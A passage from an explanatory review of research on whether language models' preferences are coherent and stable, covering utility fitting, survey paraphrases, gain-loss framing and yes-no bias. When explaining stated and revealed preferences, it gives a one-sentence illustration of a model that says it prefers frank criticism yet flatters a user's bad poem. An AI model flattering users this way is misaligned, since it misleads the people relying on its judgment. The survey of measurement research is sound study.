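# How Coherent and Stable Are Language Model Preferences?

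## What it means for a language model's preferences to be coherent and stable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When a user asks an assistant to choose between two outcomes, it usually picks one, and researchers have used these choices to study what they call the preferences of language models. A preference in this sense is a tendency to choose or rank one option above another, whether or not the model has feelings or is conscious.

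*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes a dispute over whether such choices reflect lasting values. Some people see a model as a text generator that has no evaluative core and can play a vast number of characters, while others think models have lasting values that a series of questions can bring out. Ajayi and colleagues think that trust depends on which view is right. If an agent's choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in a related one, nobody can safely rely on it, even if each choice looks reasonable on its own.

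A language model's preferences are coherent to the extent that they don't contradict each other. They are stable to the extent that they stay the same when the wording, context or time changes but nothing relevant to the choice does.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers first pretrain a model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this requires with a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants for himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The paper therefore compares a pretrained model to an author and calls the characters the model can write personas.

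Such a model can already act as a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant" and has the model write the Assistant's next turn. Developers then improve on this with post-training, in which they adjust the model so that helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the resulting systems as "grown", in contrast to ordinary programmed software. Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model can write, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

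A study of a language model's preferences could be measuring those of the underlying network or those of a character in the text it produces. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to ascribe goals or values to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the character, as readers do with characters in a story. If they are right, most findings about "a model's preferences" concern the Assistant persona, and the same network might produce another character with different preferences.

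The prompt is the text that a model receives before it replies. It contains the user's question, any earlier conversation and usually some standing instructions from a developer. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then samples one token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a model gives the answer "A" a probability of 60 per cent and "B" 40 per cent at temperature 1, the probabilities become about 69 and 31 per cent at temperature 0.5, and about 55 and 45 per cent at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the more likely token, which here is "A".

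A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two answers are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model gives.

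A single reply is therefore weak evidence of a preference. Researchers usually ask the same question many times and record how often the model picks each option. This averages out random variation from sampling, but not variation caused by the prompt itself. For example, a model that always picks the first option will give the same answer a hundred times if the options stay in the same order, even though that answer reveals nothing about what it prefers.

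### Orderings, cycles and utility

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply a standard from decision theory, the formal study of choice, to language models. They call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.

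Suppose that a model is asked to choose between each pair of three holiday destinations, taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). It chooses Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Cardiff over Amsterdam. These choices fit a single order, so a utility function can represent them by assigning a higher number to the preferred option in each pair, such as 3 for Cardiff, 2 for Bangkok and 1 for Amsterdam. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would work equally well, because so far only their order matters.

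Now change one answer, so that the model chooses Amsterdam over Cardiff and leaves the other two choices as they were. The preferences run in a circle, and no numbers can represent them. Write u for the utility of a city. The three choices require

u(Cardiff) > u(Bangkok) > u(Amsterdam) > u(Cardiff),

which would make Cardiff's number greater than itself. The general result is a theorem: for any finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

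A chooser that flipped a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three pairwise choices are cycles. A low rate of cycles is therefore meaningful only when compared with this 25% baseline.

The traditional objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. Starting with A, the collector swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that the collector will keep paying regardless of what has happened before, which is questionable. A simpler objection is that cyclic preferences give no guidance for choosing from all three stamps at once,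 since for each stamp there is another that the collector likes better.

Philosophers disagree about whether rational preferences must be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the example of someone comparing three cars in pairs. Speed may stand out in the first comparison, safety in the second and beauty in the third. Larry Temkin and others argue that preferences formed this way need not be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". A different feature may also stand out in each comparison a language model makes, because researchers usually show models two options at a time.

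A model's choices may not show that its preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues ask a model which of two states of the world it would prefer and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B". This kind of prompt, called a forced choice, leaves no room for the reply that the two cannot sensibly be compared, although a thoughtful person might say so when asked to weigh two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If preference is simply choice, the format guarantees completeness, but if preference is a judgment that one thing is better than another, answering "A" does not by itself show that the model made such a judgment.

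A language model's answers vary from one trial to the next, so researchers treat coherence as a matter of degree. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which gives each option a utility with random noise and predicts how often the language model will choose one option over another.

### Coherence without stability, and the reverse

Preferences can be coherent without being stable, and vice versa. Suppose a model ranks three cities, from best to worst, as Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam when asked casually, and as Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff when asked the same question formally. Each ranking is coherent, since a utility function fits it, but the preferences are unstable because they change with the wording. Now suppose a model chooses Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff, regardless of how or when it is asked. Its preferences are stable, but they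 are incoherent because they form a cycle.

Incoherence and instability can look alike in pooled data. Suppose a model ranks three cities under three wordings of the same question. It answers Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam under the first wording; Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff under the second; and Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok under the third. No single ranking contains a cycle, but in the pooled answers Cardiff beats Bangkok, Bangkok beats Amsterdam, and Amsterdam beats Cardiff, each two times out of three. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. The cycle arises because the model's ranking changes with the wording, so the underlying failure is instability.

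Ajayi and colleagues argue that utility functions are easy to fit, and that a better test of coherence is whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. Suppose a model would rather fund ten scholarships than a new library. Offered twenty scholarships or the library, it should still choose the scholarships, unless there is some special reason why more of them would be worse. A model that switches to the library has cyclic preferences, since it prefers twenty scholarships to ten, ten to the library, and the library to twenty. A study confined to the original options would have missed this cycle.

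### Which changes ought to matter

To judge stability, a researcher has to decide which changes are irrelevant to the choice. Some clearly are, such as changes to the order of the options or the letters that label them. A faithful paraphrase should not change the choice either, because it describes the same option. When describing the same option differently does change the choice, psychologists and economists call this a framing effect.

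A change in a model's answer should not count as instability when new facts or a different audience justify it. A model that recommends Cardiff may properly switch to Bangkok after learning that the traveller cannot stand rain. Similarly, a blunt verdict on a manuscript might suit the editor who asked for it but be needlessly cruel in a letter to the author.

Some cases fall between these and are hard to classify. Broome's treatment of the cars offers a rule for them. If the context affects the option, a full description of the option should include it. Otherwise, the preference should stay the same. The rule is sound but needs a limit. Someone determined to defend a model could treat every change of wording as a new option, for example by counting "Cardiff, politely described" as different from "Cardiff", and then no pattern of answers would count as inconsistent. So a test of stability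 is meaningful only if the researcher can explain, independently of the answers, why a change should make no difference.

Researchers also distinguish stated from revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a model says it prefers when asked, and a revealed preference is what its choices or conduct in a task imply. For example, a model may say it prefers frank criticism to flattery but reveal the opposite preference by praising a user's bad poem. Mazeika and colleagues rely mainly on stated preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely declined to follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, and most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. The distinction is a little awkward for language models, because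 stating a preference and acting on one may both consist of producing text. The two differ in the task, since a model states a preference when it answers a question about its preferences and reveals one when it has to favour an option while doing something else.

### Why philosophers care

The philosopher Sharon Street defends Humean constructivism, a theory of what makes it true that someone has reason to do something. She holds that such a claim is true when it is "entailed from within the practical point of view", a formula that Schwartz and Velasco quote and criticise in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (2018). Roughly, the claim must follow from what the agent already values, given the facts. Realists hold that such truths are independent of what anyone values. In Street's example, Ann values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy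 a calculator. Ann is mistaken by her own standards, since a calculator would help her count. Schwartz and Velasco object that Ann's outlook entails a decision to buy a calculator, not a claim about her reasons, but their amended formula still makes the truth of the claim depend on her own commitments. Kantian constructivists believe that reasoning as such commits every agent to morality. Street disagrees, and accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued suffering above all would have reason to torture people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains.

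A theory like Humean constructivism needs an evaluative standpoint to start from: a set of value judgments connected enough that some of them give grounds for criticising others. Ann is mistaken only because the love of counting and the indifference to calculators belong to one outlook. If a model expressed the love of counting under one wording and the indifference under another, and nothing connected the two, there would be no mistake and the theory would have no standpoint to start from. Critics also charge that Street's view does not deal well with reasons that develop over time, which is a further problem here because a model's outlook might shift between one prompt and the next. Coherent and stable preferences would be evidence of a unified standpoint, though how far they could establish one is a harder question.

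Researchers have studied the coherence and stability of model preferences in very different ways. Some put survey questions to a model in many wordings, or collect thousands of forced choices and fit a utility function to them. Others check a model's decisions against the axioms of rational choice used in economics, or change the stakes and the surrounding task to see whether a choice stays the same. Some studies compare what models say they prefer with what they then do, and others follow the assistant persona through long conversations to see whether it drifts. Developers can also retrain a model's character and measure the effect, or look for the values that assistants express in conversations with real users.

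## Asking the same question in other words

The simplest way to test whether a preference is stable is to ask about it twice in different words. If the answer changes, the cause may be random variation, a bias the model picked up from human writing in its training data, or a real difference in meaning between the two wordings. Researchers have mainly tested this by giving models questionnaires about values in varied formats, and by borrowing experiments in which psychologists describe one decision in two ways.

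### Questionnaires written for people

Early results were discouraging. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the answers to correct for this bias, the responses were close to random, regardless of model size. This also cast doubt on claims that models share the opinions of particular groups, because a model that answers at random will most resemble whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. But the survey mostly covers facts such as work and housing, which don't apply to a model, so random answers are weak evidence about values.

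People's answers also depend on how a survey words its questions, so models might simply have learned this habit from people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with nine models. Most did not show the human pattern, and they reacted to changes that make no significant difference to people.

How unstable a model's answers appear depends on the measure. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), researchers used eight different prompts to ask models 249 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about social, political and religious values. The answers differed for 56.3 per cent of the questions. Yet for 95.5 per cent, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the one next to it. A model that switches between "agree" and "strongly agree" is inconsistent on the first measure but fairly steady on the second.

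The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that asks how far people agree with political statements and places them on left-right and libertarian-authoritarian scales. Paul Röttger and colleagues gave it to models in 2024 and found that the results depended on how the prompt told the models to stick to multiple choice, according to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026). *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Moore and colleagues found models somewhat more consistent across variations of value-laden questions than other studies suggested, though they could still contradict themselves on controversial topics.

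The problem persists in newer surveys. In a 2026 study that Huang, Padó and Weeber also describe, Rupprecht and colleagues varied World Values Survey questions. Larger models were generally steadier, but all of them still reacted to paraphrases and to the order of the answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples, and the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because models favoured options that came later in the list. On a question with five options, that is most of the distance between neighbouring answers. A new order gives no reason to answer differently, and a consistent shift in one direction is not random noise. Surveys of people also find order effects, but these are usually modest. The study kept half of the samples reversed so that the bias would cancel in the average, but this does not make any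 single answer more reliable.

### Three assumptions about culture

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind using surveys to judge which culture a model reflects. Stability means that answers stay the same when only the format changes. Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given culture. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which were leading models at the time but are now old.

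Researchers tested stability by asking models 180 opinion questions, varying whether the answers ran up or down the scale and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the answer. Every model's answers shifted significantly. A change of format often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the differences between average answers in 15 countries.

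Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences in a task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged the pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on preferences between a long-term and a short-term outlook, but only a statistically insignificant 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some of the ratings. It is less clear that these changes count as instability, because a judgment reached after writing out reasons may properly differ from a snap judgment. A coach may also look for different things in a letter than an employer does, though Khan and colleagues think the three roles should not lead to different views of it.

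To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer a values survey on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six of the survey's dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance. Answers from real people gave a similar result, so the problem seems to lie in the assumption that a few dimensions are enough to group cultures, and not specifically in the models.

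The models did worse on steerability. When a prompt told them to answer like people from a given country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. But this tests impersonation, and a model could impersonate people poorly while having stable preferences of its own.

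In Mazeika and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's forced choices suggested that it values people's lives differently depending on their country. Khan and colleagues revisited this finding in their last experiment. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o again favoured some of 11 countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how the question is asked and do not reveal stable internal preferences. GPT-4o may instead have a slight preference that appears only when it has to choose. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, and it covers only GPT-4o.

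### Short answers and long ones

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked whether models express the same values in short survey answers, which may be a single letter, as in the replies of several paragraphs that assistants typically give. They used DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of values for each action. In one, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it goes with honesty and courage, and keeping quiet goes with privacy and independence. From a model's short choices, the researchers estimated how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. Then they asked for long answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, the most important first, and treated values that appeared earlier as more strongly preferred.

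The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly, and so did preferences from long answers of different lengths. Post-training made the models a little more consistent. All the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and came from five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The method assumes that a model puts its most important argument first, as instructed. A small model may not do this well, so some of the inconsistency could be a failure to follow instructions.

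### Tracing a change of stance inside the network

Most paraphrase studies vary the wording loosely, but Huang, Padó and Weeber rewrote 239 policy statements by fixed grammatical rules to learn which kind of change affected the answers. For example, a statement that organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate might become "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request". Other rewrites reversed the meaning, so a consistent model would reverse its answer. Four small models, two from the Gemma 3 family and two from Qwen3, rated each statement thirty times on a scale from 1 to 7.

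When a model's ratings were clearly for or against a policy in both versions of a question, they contradicted each other in 0 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the rewrite. Contradictions were most common when the rewrite reversed the meaning. The larger model in each family had fewer contradictions, but it also gave clear ratings less often. For the smallest Gemma model, wording affected the rating more than chance did, but less than the policy itself. Repeating the same prompt typically changed the rating by 0.24 to 0.42 points, a rewrite with the same meaning changed it by 0.63 to 1.23 points, and a different policy changed it by more than 2 points.

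Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable. In all four models, the meaning-preserving rewrite with the smallest effect was replacing "request" with "make a request", which doesn't change the emphasis. The phrasing "It is the vaccination certificate that..." had a larger effect, and it hints at a contrast with something else that organisers should not be able to request. A careful reader might respond to that hint too.

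The researchers then used activation patching to look inside the models. A network processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers saved the model's activations as it processed the original statement. Then they ran it on the rewrite, replaced one layer's activations at the last position before the answer with the saved ones, and checked how far the rating moved back towards the original. Replacing the whole output of a middle or late layer moved the rating back the most.

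Replacing the output of a late layer can undo a change of stance, but this doesn't show where the change begins. That output already contains most of what the model has worked out about the statement, so we would expect replacing it to restore the answer. The experiment also doesn't show whether rewording the statement disturbed a settled opinion or the model worked out a new answer each time.

### The same risk as a gain and as a loss

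Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made another kind of test famous in 1981. Suppose that a disease threatens 300 people and a health official must choose between two programmes:

| Description | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 100 people are saved | One-third chance that all 300 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is |
| Losses | 200 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 300 do |

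Each programme saves 100 people on average, but the second relies on a one-third chance of saving all 300, so someone who dislikes risk can sensibly prefer the first. Each programme is the same in both rows, because if exactly 100 of the 300 are saved, 200 die, and if all 300 are saved, nobody dies. An official who chooses programme 1 from the top row should therefore choose it from the bottom row too. Many people instead take the certain option when they read about lives saved and gamble when they read about deaths. One defence of this switch is that "100 people are saved" could mean "at least 100", while "200 people die" sounds exact. A good experiment has to rule out the "at least" reading.

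*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version, in which a single action either succeeds or fails. Its 240 scenarios covered health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each prompt gave either the chance of success, such as 60 per cent, or the matching chance of not succeeding, 40 per cent. The model recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5. The seven models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B.

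Giving the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the recommendation in 32.4 per cent of cases, but switched it between yes and no in only 0.63 per cent. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. The average risk rating was 0.285 points higher under the failure wording, and it rose in all seven models. The increase was largest when success was unlikely. It was 0.535 points at a 20 per cent chance of success and 0.109 points at 80 per cent. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3 per cent of cases, and Qwen least often, in 21.6 per cent. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4 per cent of cases and was no more stable than the older GPT-4.1-mini.

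Random variation explains little of this. In a smaller test with three of the models and 32 scenarios, the researchers ran each prompt three times. Under conversational wording, answers to repeats of the same prompt differed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed in 34.3 per cent. The average risk shift in this test was 0.363 points with both the original templates and the conversational paraphrases.

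It might still be reasonable to give more cautious advice to someone who mentions the chance of failure, since that person may be worried. Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Stating both probabilities in every prompt cut the changes to 6.7 per cent, about the level of the repeats. This is a useful fix, but it makes the two prompts nearly identical, so it doesn't explain why they had produced different advice. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them should cancel any hint in the wording, yet 22.8 per cent of recommendations still changed. That looks more like a bias than a sensible reading of the user. Models could have learned the bias from human writing, since people also tend to judge an option more favourably when they hear its success rate rather than its failure rate.

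### Sharing money and trading currency

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, changed the description much more. It used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, they divide it that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A player who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made little difference. The exceptions were Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered nothing or close to it.

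The researchers then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader's payoffs are the same as Player A's, but the models' offers moved towards zero. Changing the model's role alone could have a similar effect. Llama 4 Scout offered close to half when it played as A, but recommended offering almost nothing when it advised A.

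These changes are the easiest in this section to defend. A discount for a large financial institution is not an act of fairness, even if the sums match those in a game between two people, and an adviser normally serves the client. By Broome's rule, a full description of the options should include these differences. The results are evidence against a general dislike of unequal payoffs, since the dislike seems to depend on whether the models treat the problem as one of sharing. Their written reasoning also suggests that the disguise worked partly by making them draw less on the academic literature about such games, so some of the equal splits may reflect that literature more than a concern for fairness. Cook and colleagues tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most were small.

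Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested directly how readily models copy people. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then favoured Tenits too. In another experiment, the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is what anyone would choose if the currencies were equal. This still led the models to favour Tenits. They also copied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, from texts that described it as a bias. Because the prompts included the human behaviour, these experiments show that models imitate people easily, but not that a particular bias came from training.

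Models can also arrive at human-like choices in a different way from people. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, to choose between standard and premium products. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade than when it suggested a routine purchase. One theory is that people do this because such cues make them care more about quality and less about price. Among the ten models for which the researchers could measure this, both changes appeared in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue. Some cues give a real reason to spend more, since a treat is supposed to be nice. But paying with a gift card also had an effect, though a smaller one, even though the buyer could keep any unspent balance. Larger models were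 not reliably less sensitive to the cues.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic moral dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models showed a stronger omission bias, the preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could change the decision even when the action stayed the same. Cheung and colleagues did not find this bias toward "no" in people.

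The two biases probably have different explanations. Many people also prefer inaction in moral dilemmas, so models may have learned an exaggerated form of a human tendency. Some moral philosophers would deny that this is a bias, because they think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The yes-no bias is harder to defend. An undecided person could honestly say no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", but a model that usually does so reveals little about what it favours. Human habits don't obviously explain this bias either, since people answering surveys tend to lean towards agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Braun that asked models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, and found that they leaned towards "no" in English.

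In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

### Do forced answers hide a steadier judgment?

One reply to these findings is that models have steadier views than their one-word answers suggest. The best evidence for this comes from Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which follows up the work of Cheung and colleagues using much newer models. It covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and its main results come from 18 moral dilemmas.

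The study separates a model's opinion from its bias towards a particular form of answer. For example, a model might support an action 90 per cent of the time when supporting it means saying "yes", but only 50 per cent of the time when supporting it means saying "no". The difference, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, measures the bias towards "yes". The sum minus one, 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, measures the model's opinion with that bias cancelled out. Both measures run from −1 to 1. Haonan Huang could measure several such biases by varying the question, the order of the answers and their labels separately.

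By this measure, the newer models appear no better, since every model showed at least one pull in every setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a total pull of −0.91 in the yes-no test, with −0.70 from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no pull in the same test. But when the labels were neutral, such as A and B, it favoured whichever answer meant approval of what the question asked about, with a pull of +0.42. Reversing the question and the order of "yes" and "no" would not have revealed this. Extended reasoning reduced some pulls but not others.

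The same models were much more consistent when they did not have to answer yes or no. Haonan Huang also had them rate the options on 24 versions of a numerical scale, and the estimated opinions varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions. In another test, the models stated a decision in their own words and two other models classified it. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of the answers, and whenever both found one, they agreed on which side the model had taken. These decisions matched the numerical ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87.

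A simple model of the data explains how large pulls and steady opinions can go together. It gives the probability of supporting an action as

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's opinion, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the answer shifts from no to yes as the opinion changes. The sign before m depends on whether the format favours the action. Suppose that m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. If the model is undecided, so that θ is 0, the format moves its support from 12 per cent to 88 per cent. If θ is 0.8, support stays above 99 per cent either way. A model can therefore be steady on questions where it has a firm opinion and very unstable on close ones. This may be why Moore and colleagues found inconsistency on controversial topics, and why a small set of easy questions can make a model look more stable than it is.

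The reply explains the yes-no bias well but other findings less well. The free answers do not show that it also holds when the facts are described differently, because the text of each dilemma stayed the same. The dilemmas are also well known enough that the models may have seen them in training. Nair and Wang found that small models were inconsistent even in long answers, though they measured broad values rather than decisions about particular cases. Forced answers cannot explain the gain-loss results, because Zhang and colleagues let the models answer "uncertain" and almost a third of the recommendations still changed.

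## Fitting a utility function to thousands of forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues collected about 179,000 forced choices from a model and checked whether a single set of numbers could account for them. Their results are the strongest case so far that language models have something like a system of values, and that it becomes more orderly as models become more capable.

### From A-or-B answers to utilities

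The study used 500 short descriptions of things that might happen. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concern the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. The researchers tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, ranging from small ones with about half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

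The researchers asked a model to choose between the outcomes in each pair twenty times, ten times with each outcome listed first. They sampled every answer independently, so the model could not stay consistent by looking back at its earlier answers. This makes any consistency more impressive than it would be in a person filling in a long questionnaire.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers asked about only 8,965 of them, or 7 per cent. They began with random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and fitted provisional utilities to the answers. Then they favoured pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and they refitted the utilities after each batch. Comparisons between close outcomes are more informative because the answers are harder to predict. Chess tournaments often pair players with similar scores for the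 same reason.

To turn the answers into utilities, the researchers used the Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The mean is the outcome's typical utility, and the variance reflects how much the utility changes from one trial to the next. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw on that trial, so

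P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose that x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The variances add up to 1, so the formula gives Φ(1), and the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If both variances were 2 instead, it would give Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent. The same gap in utility produces a weaker preference when there is more noise.

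The formula also predicts choices between pairs the model has not been asked about. If another outcome, z, has a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.5, the model should choose y over z 84 per cent of the time and x over z about 98 per cent. If it usually chose z over x, the choices would form a cycle and no set of means could fit them. The researchers therefore left some randomly chosen pairs out of the fit and counted how often the fitted utilities predicted the favoured option in them.

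Only the differences between utilities matter, measured relative to the noise. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. A utility of zero therefore doesn't mean that an outcome is neutral, and a negative utility doesn't mean that it is bad.

### More capable models give more orderly answers

Mazeika and colleagues describe their findings as effects of scale, but their graphs order the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, so the trends concern general ability at least as much as size. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to have more accurate fitted utilities (a correlation of 0.76) and fewer cycles in their preferences.

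For comparison, the researchers also fitted utilities to a chooser that picked "A" or "B" at random:

| Measure | Random chooser | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured option | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Probability of a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

The random chooser scores above 50 per cent on the first measure because twenty coin tosses rarely split evenly. Its cycle rate of 33 per cent is also higher than the 25 per cent expected from ideal coin tosses, so GPT-4o's rate is best compared with the 33 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues put the rate below 1 per cent for the largest models, although the logarithm they report for GPT-4o converts to about 2.5 per cent, which is still very low.

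It is less clear that the trend shows values emerging. A small model may misunderstand what it means for the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates by two percentage points, or struggle with the answer format. Either problem would add noise to its choices and create cycles. Perhaps small and large models have similar preferences, and the method measures them better in models that understand the prompts better.

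Many of the comparisons are also easy. A random pair may compare an asteroid impact with a free kayak, which almost any competent reader would rank the same way. The Thurstonian model predicts that reversals will be most common when two utilities are close, so accuracy could be 92 per cent across random pairs but much lower on hard choices.

Transitive choices also don't have to reflect values. A program that always picked the shorter description would never produce a cycle, and a utility function based on length would fit its choices perfectly. GPT-4o is clearly not choosing by length, but it might be ranking outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sound. We could not tell from a good fit whether it was doing that or judging how good the outcomes are.

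### Gambles, plans and delays

Gambles provide a stricter test. An agent that maximises expected utility values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a model's utility is −1 for receiving nothing and 0.6 for receiving $100, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2. Mazeika and colleagues used more A-or-B questions to measure the utility of gambles, then compared the measured utilities with these weighted averages. The average difference was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

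A similar but weaker trend appeared when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning.

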